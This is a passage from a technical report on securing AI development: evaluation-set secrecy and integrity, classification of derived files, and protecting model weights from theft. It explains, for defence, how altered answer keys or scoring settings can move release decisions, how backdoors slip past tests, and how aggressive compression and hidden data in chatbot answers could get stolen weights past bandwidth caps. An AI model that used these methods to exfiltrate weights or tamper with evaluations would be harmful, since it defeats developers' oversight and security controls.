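**Hosted testing** means that the tester runs the test and returns only the results. In July 2026 NIST (2026) announced a programme that tests volunteers' models on unseen data in an isolated environment, partly to prevent contamination. The questions stay with the tester only if the developer gives the tester the model. If the tester sends questions to a closed model over the internet, the developer's servers receive every one, and the tester has to rely on a promise not to keep them, such as the one in the EU code of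 practice. Letting the tester run the closed weights avoids this but puts the weights at risk.

Nusrat (2026), in *MedPhysBench*, combines several of these methods in a test of radiation-dose calculations and similar problems. Programs generate the questions, so a new set costs almost nothing to produce. In outline, it works as follows:

1. Nusrat publishes the programs and a set of practice questions.
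2. A secret 32-byte key *K* produces a starting number for each real test question *i*: *s*ᵢ = HMAC(*K*, *i*), where HMAC is a method for making message authentication codes. Nobody can predict *s*ᵢ without the key.
3. The program uses *s*ᵢ to choose the details of the question, such as the depth of a tumour, and calculates the answer.
4. Nusrat publishes a hash that commits to the 1,200 test questions, and runs the test for anyone who submits a model.
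5. If the questions leak, a new key produces a fresh set.

The hash would reveal a later change to the questions, much as a developer's commitment to its training log would reveal a change to the log. But the design still exposes the questions to model providers during testing, as Nusrat acknowledges. A developer could also use the public programs to generate any number of similar questions and train on them, which would raise its score on this test more than its general ability.

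### Tests with hazardous content

To test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, a tester may need questions about how to make one and an answer key with the correct method. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls such material an information hazard, meaning information that may be harmful to share. Researchers who publish such studies could also unintentionally break national security laws or weapons treaties.

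Marker strings and public passwords are no use here, because they leave the content available to people. Testers have three main options:

- **Keep the test private.** The developers behind *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) used private evaluations for the biological tasks that correspond directly to harmful agents.
- **Test something similar but harmless.** A tester might measure how much a model helps people to make ordinary medicines or grow low-risk bacteria.
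- **Restrict access by level of danger.** *BioTIER* (2026) divides biological questions into three levels of risk. Models should answer the safest for everyone, the middle level only for verified researchers, and the most dangerous for nobody. Even biosecurity specialists who want the most dangerous questions for testing would need extra vetting.

Leaving hazardous material out of a test makes it easier to share but a less direct measure of risk. The Virology Capabilities Test asks about laboratory methods and excludes explicitly hazardous content. *Beam Model Technical Report* therefore treats it as a measure of risk-related knowledge, not of whether a model could help someone carry out an entire attack.

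A test's subject alone does not show which kind of secrecy the test needs. *Deterministic access to global viral sequence data enables robust agentic scientific discovery* (2026) tests how well AI agents retrieve data on viruses. It withholds the full test only to keep it out of training data, and other researchers can request a copy.

### When secrecy can end

Secrecy against contamination matters only while someone still uses the test to measure new models. Once the test has been replaced and its questions will not be reused, the developer can publish them without spoiling any future result, and outsiders can then check the old scores. If a test has accidentally become public and several developers' models have already trained on it, keeping the original secret does not make it useful again.

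Hazardous content in a test still needs to be kept secret after the test is retired. A method for making a pathogen more dangerous, for example, is just as useful to an attacker as it was before. The need for secrecy might end if the information became common knowledge or an effective defence made it harmless, but nobody can set a date for that in advance.

If a hazardous test leaked into training data, the test would no longer be valid and the model would learn the dangerous material. Developers therefore need to keep such tests out of their own training data and away from outsiders.

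### Why a public benchmark needs integrity

Suppose the example developer uses a public benchmark of 200 multiple-choice questions, with four options each, to test whether a model knows how to attack computer networks. Its policy requires extra safeguards before release if the model scores 82% or more. The new model gets 170 questions right, which is 85%. Now suppose the answer key is wrong for 10 of the 200 questions.

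| State of the answer key | Answers that match the key | Score | Extra safeguards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 keys are correct | 170 | 85% | Yes |
| 10 keys are wrong at random | About 162 | 81% | No |
| 10 keys are wrong, all for questions the model gets right | 160 | 80% | No |

In the random case, about 8.5 of the wrong keys fall on questions that the model answers correctly, so it loses 8.5 marks. The other 1.5 fall on questions that it gets wrong. Its wrong answer happens to match the wrong key about one time in three, which adds 0.5 marks:

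170 − 8.5 + 0.5 = 162

Either way, the developer releases the model without safeguards that its own policy requires. An attacker could cause this without touching the model or stealing anything. Someone who wanted to make a product look better on an ordinary test could raise its score from 85% to 90% by changing ten answer keys to match the model's mistakes.

Wrong answer keys can also help expose contamination. If 10 keys in a 200-question test were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score 95%, so a score of 99% would suggest that it had seen the answer key. OpenAI noticed something similar on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible, partly because some tests demanded details that the task descriptions didn't mention. OpenAI then found that GPT-5.2 and models from Anthropic and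 Google could all reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions from memory.

The scoring program and its settings matter as much as the answers. When the Soofi S developers first ran a set of 500 mathematics problems, their program cut off each response at the first blank line or after 1,024 tokens. Many responses ended before the model had given a result, and it scored 9.8%. After the developers removed the blank-line rule and raised the limit to 4,096 tokens, the same model scored 79.4%. They had chosen the original settings by mistake, but an insider could choose such settings on purpose.

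A developer should sign the questions, answers, scoring program and settings together, as it would the files of a published model. The team whose model is being tested should not be able to change any of them on its own. Before each run, the developer should check its copy against the signed version and record that copy's hash with the results.

Signing an evaluation set does not correct mistakes already in it. Nusrat examined nine answers from the four best models that had been marked wrong, and found that four of the answers followed the official guidance on points where the questions misstated it or left something open. For strong models, a large share of the remaining "errors" may be faults in the test.

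### The case for public tests

Secrecy makes these faults harder to find. OpenAI audited 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model often failed, and found serious problems in 59.4% of them. It recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, then audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent programmer's audit, reports that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable. A private test might contain as many errors, but only its owner could look for them.

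Public tests also let outsiders check a developer's claims. If only the developer can see a test, it could choose questions that suit its model, or report only the tests on which the model did well. NIST notes that published records of test runs let outsiders work out how far a loophole had affected results on SWE-bench. Xiao and Cheng's study of contamination also depended on published data. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, consistent practices for making evaluations valid, transparent and reproducible are "only beginning to emerge".

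However, openness does not guarantee that anyone will fix a fault. The programmer who audited SWE-Bench Pro reported the problems to its maintainers and got no reply. Developers can also tune a model to a public test without training on the exact questions. Qin and colleagues repeated an experiment called MaxxBench, which alters the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 83.8% of the original tasks but 68.0% of the altered ones. The drop of almost 16 points suggests that the original score partly reflected familiarity with the tasks, although some altered tasks may be harder.

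For tests without hazardous content, a developer can get much of the benefit of both approaches by publishing a representative sample and keeping the rest secret, as NIST also suggests. Outsiders can check the sample for faults, and a model that does much better on the sample than on the secret questions has probably trained on the sample. The developer can let an independent expert audit the secret questions, and publish them when it retires the test. A hazardous test should stay secret, so the developer has to rely on vetted experts to check it.

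### Recommended classes

The example developer's **private test set** belongs in the confidentiality-and-integrity class while it is in use. If it contains no hazardous material, a reasonable FIPS 199 rating is:

SC private test set = {(confidentiality, MODERATE), (integrity, HIGH), (availability, LOW)}

Evaluation data should be rated moderate for confidentiality because the developer can write new questions after a leak, although it may trust inflated scores until it notices the leak. The integrity rating should be high because the developer uses the data to decide whether a model is safe to release. The availability rating should be low because an outage would only delay testing. Hazardous questions need a high confidentiality rating, and the developer should store them on a separate system from the ordinary ones.

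The **published benchmark** belongs in the integrity-only class, in line with Booth and colleagues' advice to monitor the confidentiality of test data only if it is not public:

SC published benchmark = {(confidentiality, NA), (integrity, MODERATE), (availability, LOW)}

A moderate integrity rating is enough if people use the benchmark mainly to compare products, because an altered copy would mislead customers and researchers but would not directly lead to the release of a dangerous model. The rating should be high if anyone uses the benchmark to make release decisions, as in the 200-question example.

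## What class does a derived file take, and when does a class change?

Most of a developer's files are made from other files. Training turns data into weights, and compression turns weights into a smaller copy. In the 1970s, security researchers worked out how a derived file should get its class from its inputs. By default, it is as secret as its most secret input and only as trustworthy as its least trustworthy input. Someone with the authority can make an exception to either rule, but needs evidence to justify it.

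### The secrecy rule

*Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973) presents a mathematical model of a secure computer, developed for the US Air Force. Stopping people from opening files above their clearance is not enough to make a computer secure. A later volume of the same name (Bell, 1974) explains that a program able to read a secret file and write to an unclassified one might copy secrets into the unclassified file. That file's label would then be wrong, and the system would have lost control of the information. The \*-property ("star property") prevents this by letting a program read files only at or below its current level and add to files only at or above it.

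Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, extended the idea to anything a program computes from several sources. With ordered levels, such as the FIPS 199 ratings, the result takes the highest:

secrecy(result) = max(secrecy(input 1), secrecy(input 2), …)

Some labels don't rank above or below one another. In Denning's example, a system holds medical, financial and criminal records, and a combination of medical and financial information may go only into a file that carries both labels. Mathematicians call this arrangement of classes a *lattice*, because any two classes have a single lowest class that covers both.

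Information keeps its class when it passes through an intermediate file. If private data shapes a checkpoint, a model built from that checkpoint inherits the data's class. Information can also pass without being copied. Suppose *b* is not 0, and a program sets it to 0 exactly when a secret number *a* is 0. Anyone who then looks at *b* learns whether *a* is 0. Similarly, when a developer picks the best of ten checkpoints by their scores on a private test, the choice reveals some information about the test, though at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits.

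The rule gives a minimum, because a derived file can be more sensitive than any of its inputs. Denning notes that a system can separately control a list of names, a list of salaries and the pairing of the two. Similarly, the example developer's web text, licensed data and commissioned data rate no higher than moderate for confidentiality, but its closed weights rate high because of what a thief could do with them. A developer should therefore also ask the two questions about the derived file itself, and use the stricter class.

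### The trust rule

Biba, another researcher of the period, applied the same reasoning to integrity. Purdue University's course slides describe one of Biba's policies, the low-water mark. A program that reads an untrusted file drops to that file's level, and so does any file the program then modifies:

trust(result) = min(trust(input 1), trust(input 2), …)

Trust here means how confident the developer can be that a file's contents are sound, while a FIPS 199 integrity rating measures the harm that altering the file would do. Public web text has low trust because anyone could have written it, but a high integrity rating because altering it could plant a backdoor.

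A product's need for integrity protection extends to its inputs. If a developer uses one dataset for both a classroom demonstration and a bank's model, the dataset needs as much integrity protection as the bank's model. This is why the reward model and the training data both have high integrity ratings.

### A model trained on web text and medical records

Suppose the example developer pretrains a medical model on public web text and then trains it on 100,000 private patient records that three hospitals provided and checked for errors.

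| | Web text | Patient records | Medical model, by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality rating | NA | HIGH | HIGH |
| Trust | Low | High | Low |

The model gets the worse value in each row. The secrecy rule becomes stricter still if the developer uses lists of authorised readers instead of ratings, as Wutschitz, Köpf and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Privacy in Machine Learning Pipelines from an Information Flow Control Perspective*, propose. Only people who may read every record may then use the model:

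readers(model) = readers(record 1) ∩ readers(record 2) ∩ …

If each hospital lets only its own doctors see its records, nobody may see all the records, so nobody may use a model trained on them. Letting anyone use it is a *declassification*, a deliberate decision to widen access.

The developer cannot easily separate the hospitals' data after training. *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture* (2023) explains that ordinary models mix information from all their training data and cannot use only the part that a particular user is allowed to see.

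Under a simpler rule in US government guidance, organisations should classify an AI system's inputs and outputs at the same level, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025). This is sensible for a summary of a patient's file. But if the developer counts the training records as inputs, even an answer about the normal dose of paracetamol becomes as restricted as those records.

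### Evidence for relaxing the secrecy rule

Cryptography depends on exceptions to the secrecy rule. A developer computes its public key from the same secret numbers as its private key, and the hash of its closed weights from the weights. It can publish both because nobody knows a practical way to recover the secret inputs from them. Bell likewise exempted a program from the \*-property only if someone had shown that it would not cause the leaks the property was meant to prevent. For the medical model, the developer would have to show that nobody can work back from the model to the patients.

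One form of evidence is a memorisation test, in which the developer gives the model the start of a record and checks whether it can complete the rest. Suppose the model completes none of 1,000 randomly chosen records. The developer can then be 95% confident that the model would complete fewer than about 0.3% of all the records, because

(1 − 0.003)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

But 0.3% of 100,000 records is still 300 patients. The result also covers only the kind of prompt that the developer tried, so the test can prove that a model leaks but can't rule it out.

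*Differential privacy* gives a stronger guarantee. The developer limits each person's influence on training and adds random noise. Let *D* and *D*′ be two datasets that differ only in one patient's data. For any set of possible results *S*, the training method *f* must satisfy

Pr[*f*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*f*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ

where δ is a very small number. If ε is 1, a result that had a 1% chance without the patient's data has at most about a 2.7% chance with it. An attacker who sees the result therefore learns little about the patient.

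The guarantee weakens when several people's records reveal the same fact, such as a disease that runs in a family. For a group of four, ε is effectively four times as large. The table does not account for δ.

| ε | Largest change in probability, one patient | Largest change, family of four |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 1.5 times |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 55 times |
| 10 | 22,000 times | 2 × 10¹⁷ times |

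Wutschitz and colleagues write that only values of ε up to 1 give meaningful protection in theory, although values up to 10 have stopped known attacks in practice. They add that people still disagree about which values are safe, that the noise makes models less useful, and that a developer may not know which of its records are connected.

Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, argue that keeping training examples secret conflicts with learning from them. In their test, an attacker chooses two examples, the developer trains a model on one, and the attacker inspects the model and guesses which one was used. They argue that if no attacker could guess better than chance, a classifier could not tell a cat from a dog. This rules out perfect secrecy for every example, but not the partial protection that differential privacy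 offers with a larger ε. They accept that few developers need to protect every example, and suggest leaving private data out of training or letting only authorised users see the outputs of a model trained on it.

A developer can also avoid the need for an exception by training the model only on public text and letting it look up private records when someone asks a question. The weights then contain nothing from the records, and the model answers a doctor using only records that the doctor may read. Wutschitz and colleagues compared this design with others on two collections of scientific articles and found that it best combined usefulness with strict access control. The result may not carry over to the medical model, which might need to learn patterns across thousands of patients.

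Booth and colleagues let each developer decide whether to limit a model trained on sensitive data to people already cleared for that data. The lattice rule starts from the same point but keeps the model restricted by default if nobody makes a decision. This is safer because a developer could otherwise release a model without anyone having considered the records in it.

### Evidence for trusting a model more than its data

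Many people rely on models trained on web text for important work, which the trust rule would forbid, so developers make this exception all the time. Biba's *ring policy*, also in Purdue University's slides, lets a program read anything without losing its integrity level, on the assumption that the program processes its inputs correctly. A developer that sells a web-trained model makes the same assumption about its own filtering, training and testing.

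The evidence for this assumption is weaker than the evidence for secrecy. Filters reject most planted text, but by Graf and colleagues' estimate an attacker could make up for this by trying more pages. Capability tests can also miss a backdoor, as they did in Hu and colleagues' experiment. Trying every possible trigger is not practical. Three words from a vocabulary of 50,000 can form

50,000³ = 1.25 × 10¹⁴

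triggers, which would take about four years to test at a million prompts a second. Differential privacy doesn't help much either. It limits the influence of one document, but for the 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments the limit is e^(250ε), or about 10¹⁰⁸ when ε is 1.

Testing can still justify a narrower exception. If doctors check the medical model's answers to 5,000 typical cases, the developer learns how often it makes ordinary mistakes, but not whether someone has trained it to misbehave when it sees a trigger that those cases don't contain.

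A developer or customer can give the model less authority instead of trusting it more. In *The Custody Envelope Threshold*, Brandes (2026) scores an outside file's authority on a scale from 0 to 3. The organisation's abilities to identify the file, control how it enters and withdraw it should each score at least as high. If any scores lower, the organisation can reduce the file's authority. For example, a hospital could let the medical model suggest a prescription for a doctor to approve, but not let it order the drug. Brandes illustrates the scale with examples and does not measure whether it prevents harm, but the principle is sound for a model whose training data nobody can fully check.

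### Classes for common derivatives

| Derived file | Confidentiality | Integrity protection |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Same as the final weights, unless it is much less capable and has not seen the private data | Same as the final weights while anyone may resume training from it |
| Optimiser state | Same as its checkpoint | Same as its checkpoint |
| Compressed copy | Same as the original | Same as the original if people rely on it equally |
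| Adapter | At least that of the data that trained it | Same as the model it modifies |
| Distilled model | Same as the larger model until tests justify an exception | Depends on its own use |

A **checkpoint** inherits its class only from the data the model had seen when the checkpoint was saved. For example, a checkpoint of the medical model saved before its second stage of training contains nothing from the patient records. But a late checkpoint from before safety training can be more dangerous than the finished model, because it may not refuse harmful requests.

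The **optimiser state** cannot answer questions, but it is useful to anyone who wants to continue training. It also carries traces of recent data. The first of Adam's two running averages, *m*, usually combines the old average with the latest adjustment signal, *g*, like this:

new *m* = 0.9 × *m* + 0.1 × *g*

The last 22 steps account for about 90% of the total, since 1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90. If those steps used patient records, the file contains information from those records. Recovering a record would be difficult because each step averages over many examples, but the developer gains little by giving the file a lower class than its checkpoint.

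A **compressed copy** normally keeps most of the original's abilities, so it should stay on a server as secure as the original's. It is also faster to steal. At 4 bits per weight, the closed model would shrink from 1 terabyte to about 500 gigabytes, and a thief could copy it in half the time.

An **adapter**, or adaptation layer, is a small file of extra weights. In a common design, the original has a square grid of *d* × *d* weights, *W*, and the adapter supplies two thin grids, *B* and *A*, whose product the program adds to it:

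*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

If *d* is 8,192 and the thin grids are 16 numbers wide, the adapter has 262,144 numbers instead of 67 million, or 0.4% as many. An adapter this small still inherits the high confidentiality rating of any patient records it was trained on, even if it modifies published weights, and anyone who steals it can run it with the public model. A developer can keep access separate by training one adapter for each hospital on that hospital's records alone. Once the developer merges an adapter into a model, the merged file takes the stricter of the two files' classes.

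A **distilled model** is a smaller model trained on a larger one's outputs, which can pass on memorised text and planted behaviour. The strict rule would make it as secret as the larger model. The rule would also make every answer a closed model gives a customer as secret as the model's weights, so any company that sells answers has already made an exception. One answer reveals very little about the weights, although outsiders can collect many answers. Before publishing a distilled model, a developer should test what it can do and what private text it has memorised, because a small model is not necessarily safe.

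### Publication, retirement and leaks

In Multics, an early secure operating system, a file's label stayed fixed until someone with special privileges changed it or someone deleted the file, according to the design document *Multics Security Model*. McLean (1987) argues that a security model would be too restrictive if it never let the level of a file in use change. The Multics arrangement is a reasonable compromise for AI developers, who could require a named person to approve each change and record the reason.

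Publication is the only change a developer cannot reverse, so the developer has to settle any exception for the training data before publishing. Publishing weights also makes their compressed copies effectively public, since anyone can produce them. The training log, optimiser state and private adapters keep their own classes. Published weights still need integrity protection, which signing can provide.

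Narrowing access is much harder than widening it. If a patient withdraws permission, the developer can delete the record from the dataset, but the trained weights still carry its influence. Removing that influence reliably may mean retraining the model, and Wutschitz and colleagues warn that the cost of retraining may lead organisations to put off such updates. If the system instead looks up records when it answers, the deletion can take effect at the next question.

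**Retirement** lowers a model's need for integrity protection because nobody relies on its answers any more. The weights may still need secrecy until a better model is public or the developer destroys every copy. Any patient records the weights have memorised stay sensitive even if the model is obsolete. If the developer keeps the weights as evidence or as the starting point for another model, they still need integrity protection.

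After a leak, a file's class should depend on who has it. If only one thief has the weights, the developer should keep the high rating, because every further copy adds to the harm. Once anyone can download them, the developer gains little by keeping them from its own researchers, although it should still avoid spreading any patient records they contain. The leak may also raise the class of related files. For example, an adapter for a closed model becomes more useful to a thief once the model leaks, because it is of limited use without the model.

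A developer that discovers poisoned data has less reason to trust anything made from it. If the poison entered a dataset in March, the developer has to re-examine every checkpoint, finished model, compressed copy and distilled model derived from the poisoned version. Booth and colleagues recommend tracking the provenance of a model and its derivatives, which lets the developer find these files. The developer can then restart training from the last checkpoint saved before the poisoned data arrived.

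Changing a file's class can itself reveal information. Denning points out that users can draw conclusions when a file disappears from their view. If researchers lose access to one dataset the day after a rumour about a hospital, they may guess what the dataset contains.

### The cost of over-classification

Inheritance rules tend to push files into stricter classes over time. Denning describes systems in which a file's label never falls, even if someone replaces all its contents. In such a system, one private line in a training log would restrict the log permanently. Teams face combined restrictions too, because a group can share only what every member may read. If one engineer may see pretraining and fine-tuning records and another may see fine-tuning and evaluation records, they can discuss only the fine-tuning records together, even if they are looking for a fault that began in pretraining.

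Secrecy can also prevent useful research. Souly and colleagues' experiment with Pythia depended on files that many developers would keep private. A developer can reduce these drawbacks by splitting files, so that one sensitive part does not restrict access to the rest, and by setting a date to review each class.

Outside scrutiny is harder to arrange because evaluators may need the files that a developer most wants to protect. Suppose the example developer gives six staff of an independent evaluator access similar to its own employees' access. The developer cannot veto the evaluator's reports under their agreement, but it can require narrow redactions.

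A developer can authorise people it does not employ to access files in a strict class. It can also set their access file by file, for instance by letting evaluators read training logs and run tests on a closed model without being able to copy the weights.

Each additional reader adds some risk. If 300 employees of the example developer can already read its training log, adding six evaluators gives a thief 2% more people to bribe or hack. That small increase is worth accepting if the evaluators might find a backdoor or a misleading safety claim that the company's staff have missed.

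The evaluators' reports are derived files too. Under the secrecy rule, a report that draws on secret logs would be as secret as the logs, and the public would learn nothing from it. The agreement in the example instead lets the evaluators publish everything except what the developer removes. Readers still cannot tell whether a redaction hides a valuable training method or an embarrassing mistake. Executive Order 13526 forbids US officials from classifying information to conceal violations of the law or prevent embarrassment. A developer could adopt the same rule and let the evaluators say publicly whether they think each redaction complies.

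## How do model weights differ from cryptographic keys?

Closed weights and private keys both need secrecy and integrity protection, because disclosing or altering either can do serious harm. But a developer that treated its weights as a very long key would protect them badly. The table compares a 256-bit key with the example developer's closed model, which runs on accelerators, the specialised chips that do most AI computation.

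| Property | 256-bit key | Closed weights |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 32 bytes | 1 terabyte |
| After a theft | The owner can revoke and replace it | The stolen copy keeps working |
| Small errors | One wrong bit makes it fail | A rough copy may work almost as well |
| Normal use | Outputs reveal nothing useful about the key | Answers can train an imitator |
| Exposure in use | The key can stay inside one small chip | Readable weights sit in many accelerators |

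### Size and bandwidth caps

Suppose a thief can send 1 megabit per second out of a data centre. The weights take

8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10⁶ bits per second = 8,000,000 seconds ≈ 93 days

and the key takes

256 bits ÷ 10⁶ bits per second ≈ 0.26 milliseconds

Limiting outgoing data can protect model weights because they are large, but a cryptographic key is small enough to fit within any limit that still lets a server do its job. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever method they used.

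The SL5 Standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, relies on this for its weight enclaves, the isolated zones that hold the most sensitive models. It calls for hardware that limits how fast data can leave an enclave, even if nobody notices the theft. Each company sets its own cap based on the size of its model and the attackers it expects. If the example developer wanted a theft to take a full year, it would divide the size of the weights by the number of seconds in a year, which gives a cap of about 250,000 bits per second.

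Thiergart and colleagues say the caps assume that the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave the enclave. Where it isn't, a company needs other controls. They suggest several ways to keep outputs small, such as removing the model's reasoning from its answers before sending them, or sending out only a plan for an experiment and having a weaker model outside the enclave carry it out.

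Training across several sites is harder to do under a cap because the sites have to exchange updates to the weights. If each update were as large as the weights, sending one at 1 megabit per second would take three months. The draft requires companies to move anything too large for the cap on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that daily deliveries could keep such training going, but they list the problem as an open question.

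### How compression weakens the caps

A thief does not have to send the whole terabyte. Companies already compress models to make them cheaper to run, but they need the compressed version to answer quickly. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, point out that a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later. In outline, their method works as follows:

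1. Split the weights into small groups.
2. Build a short list of typical groups, and replace each real group with the number of the closest entry on the list.
3. Work out the remaining error and compress that in the same way, up to four times in all.
4. After the theft, rebuild approximate weights from the lists and train the model briefly to recover its abilities.

They tried this on a model with 1.5 billion parameters and retrained each damaged copy on a billion tokens, about 0.01% of what the original developer had used. The scores are from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

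| Bits per weight | Share of original size | MMLU score after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 16 (original) | 100% | 56.5% (not retrained) |
| 2.03 | 13% | 55.5% |
| 1.15 | 7% | 54.9% |
| 0.58 | 4% | 48.4% |
| None (random weights) | – | 25.6% |

The last row is a control. The same retraining applied to random weights produced a model that did no better than guessing, so nearly all of the ability must have come from the compressed file.

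At 1.15 bits per weight, the example developer's closed model would shrink to about 144 gigabytes. A thief could send it in 13 days instead of 93, and the developer would have to lower its one-year cap from 250,000 to about 36,000 bits per second.

It is uncertain whether a large model would still work after such heavy compression. A 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 70.5% to 48.5% when it was compressed to about 1.5 bits per weight, though Brown and colleagues retrained it on only 50 million tokens. They also suggest that a 70-billion-parameter model might shrink 160 times, because its compressed weights stayed numerically close to the originals, but they did not test whether the model still worked. A cautious developer should base its cap on the compressed size and leave a margin for better compression methods.

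Brown and colleagues also estimated how long a thief would need to smuggle weights out inside a chatbot's ordinary answers. The number of days is

*T* = (*M* × *c*) / (*E* × *N* × *s*)

where *M* is the size of the model in bits, *c* is the fraction left after compression, *E* is the number of bits each user receives per day, *N* is the number of accounts the thief controls, and *s* is the share of each answer that can carry hidden data. They assumed a model of 1.8 trillion parameters at 2 bytes each, 32-fold compression, 200,000 accounts and a hidden share of 10%. These assumptions give the following times:

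| What each user receives per day | Without compression | With compression |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| The same text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Also 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |

If the developer has a 0.1% chance of catching the thief each day, the thief's chance of completing a theft that takes *T* days is 0.999 to the power *T*. For text alone, compression raises that chance from about 0.2% to 83%.

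The figures for accounts and hidden data are upper limits, and the calculation ignores the possibility that a busier thief is easier to catch. Comparisons between rows are more reliable than any single time estimate. Adding one image a day makes the theft about 50 times faster, a larger speedup than compression gives. Brown and colleagues therefore suggest separating the servers that hold a language model from those that produce images and speech, so that only text has to leave the language model's servers.

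### Making room for honest answers

A tight cap also limits how much output customers can receive. A token takes about 17 bits to send uncompressed, so a cap of 36,000 bits per second allows about 2,100 tokens per second across all customers.

Text compresses well, however. Rinberg and colleagues used a small language model to predict each token, so that only the parts it predicted poorly took up much space. With small adapters trained for different subjects, this reduced chatbot conversations to about 10% of their original size, compared with 77% for gzip. At 10%, the cap would allow roughly 20,000 tokens a second, enough for about 400 people receiving 50 tokens a second each. That might suit a research team but not a public chatbot. The sender and receiver must also get exactly the same numerical results from the compression model, because a tiny difference can garble the rest of the message.

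Rinberg and colleagues also tested a more extreme design, in which the large model may send only "yes" or "no". A small model attempts a problem, asks the large model ten questions about the solution and then revises it. On problems that the large model could solve and the small one could not, this method corrected 23% to 72% of the small model's answers on easier tests and 7% to 38% on harder ones.

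When the small model answered its own questions, it did nearly as well on most tests and slightly better on two, so most of the gain did not come from the large model. The large model was also given the correct solutions when it answered, which it would not have in real use. The experiment therefore does not yet show that a developer could restrict its best model to such a narrow channel and still sell most of its value.

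### Replacement

If someone copies the example developer's signing key, the developer can create a new key pair, publish the new public key and tell customers to reject the old one. This works because a signature is useful only if other people accept it. Stolen weights can't be revoked this way because a thief can run them without anyone else's acceptance. Training a better model doesn't stop the thief from using the stolen one, although it may eventually make the theft matter less.

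Quick detection and a practised replacement procedure can limit much of the damage from a stolen key. Detecting the theft of weights helps mainly if it happens before the thief has finished copying them, which is a reason to spend more on slowing and preventing theft.

Companies also replace keys on a schedule, before they know of any theft. Brown and colleagues tested the nearest equivalent for weights. A model uses some pairs of weight grids, *A* and *B*, only through their product. The developer can choose an invertible grid *R* and change both:

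*A*′ = *A* *R*⁻¹ and *B*′ = *R* *B*, so *A*′*B*′ = *A* *R*⁻¹ *R* *B* = *A* *B*

The model behaves as before, but its weights have different values. If the developer does this regularly with a new *R*, fragments that a thief copied on different days should no longer fit together.

Changing a model's weights, unlike changing a key, does not disable a complete copy that someone has already stolen. A thief who has both matrices from the same day can also use their product to convert them to a standard form, which weakens the defence. Brown and colleagues got one converted layer working again after a few dozen training steps, though rebuilding a whole model this way looked much harder.

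Brown and colleagues had more success with watermarks. They hid a 128-bit message in one layer of a model. Such a message could record when and where the developer used that copy, so if the copy were stolen and later found, the developer could work out which data centre it came from. The message was still fully readable after further training on 1.2 million tokens, but they did not test it against a thief trying to remove it.

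Watermarking and transforming the weights both complicate integrity checks, because every change to the weights changes their hash. A developer that gives each data centre its own watermark needs a separate reference hash for each copy. If it also transforms the weights every day, it needs new hashes every day.

### Tolerance, and what partial weights are worth

A thief who copies a key with one wrong bit cannot decrypt anything with it. If the thief knows that exactly one bit is wrong, flipping each bit in turn takes at most 256 attempts. But a thief who is missing half of the key has to try up to

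2¹²⁸ ≈ 3.4 × 10³⁸

possibilities, which is far beyond any computer. So a key is close to all or nothing, while the compression results show that weights lose their value gradually.

Those results concern complete but inexact copies. An interrupted theft might instead leave the thief with exact values for some layers and nothing for the rest. There is little evidence on what such a fragment is worth. Brown and colleagues assume it is worth far less than the whole model, but they do not measure its value. The Fireworks case does not settle the question, because the company confirmed only that intruders had accessed incomplete weights.

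A thief could also choose what to send first. Brown and colleagues' compression method works in rounds, with a rough version of every weight first and corrections afterwards. A thief who sent the data in that order and lost access halfway through might already have a rough version of the whole model. The developer should therefore keep a fragment in the same class as the full weights until tests show that it is useless.

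Because a model can tolerate some changes to its weights, a loss of integrity is often harder to notice in weights than in a key. A damaged encryption key usually causes an obvious failure the next time someone uses it, because the files do not decrypt. A model with some altered weights still answers, and most of its answers may be as good as before, so the developer has to look for alterations with hashes and other checks.

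### Leakage through use

A bank card can make millions of signatures without giving away its key. Cryptographers design for this by imagining a game, in which an attacker may request many outputs and then tries to learn something forbidden, such as which of two messages a ciphertext contains. As Villa and colleagues explain, cryptographers call a system secure if every efficient attacker has only a negligible advantage. In the two-message game, the advantage is how much better the attacker does than a coin toss:

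advantage = |Pr[correct guess] − ½|

The guarantee covers the mathematical design. A faulty device can still leak a key, as the RSA example showed.

No developer can offer the same guarantee for a useful model, because customers pay for answers that reflect what the model has learned. With a very simple model, the answers can even reveal the weights themselves. Suppose a classifier has two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and reports a probability *p* such that

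ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b*

An outsider queries the model with the inputs (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The outputs are *b*, *w*₁ + *b* and *w*₂ + *b*, so subtracting the first from each of the others gives both weights.

Brown and colleagues cite a 2016 attack that recovered the exact weights of a classifier, and a 2024 attack that recovered the exact final layer of a larger model. A language model has many layers between its input and output, so recovering all of its weights would be much harder.

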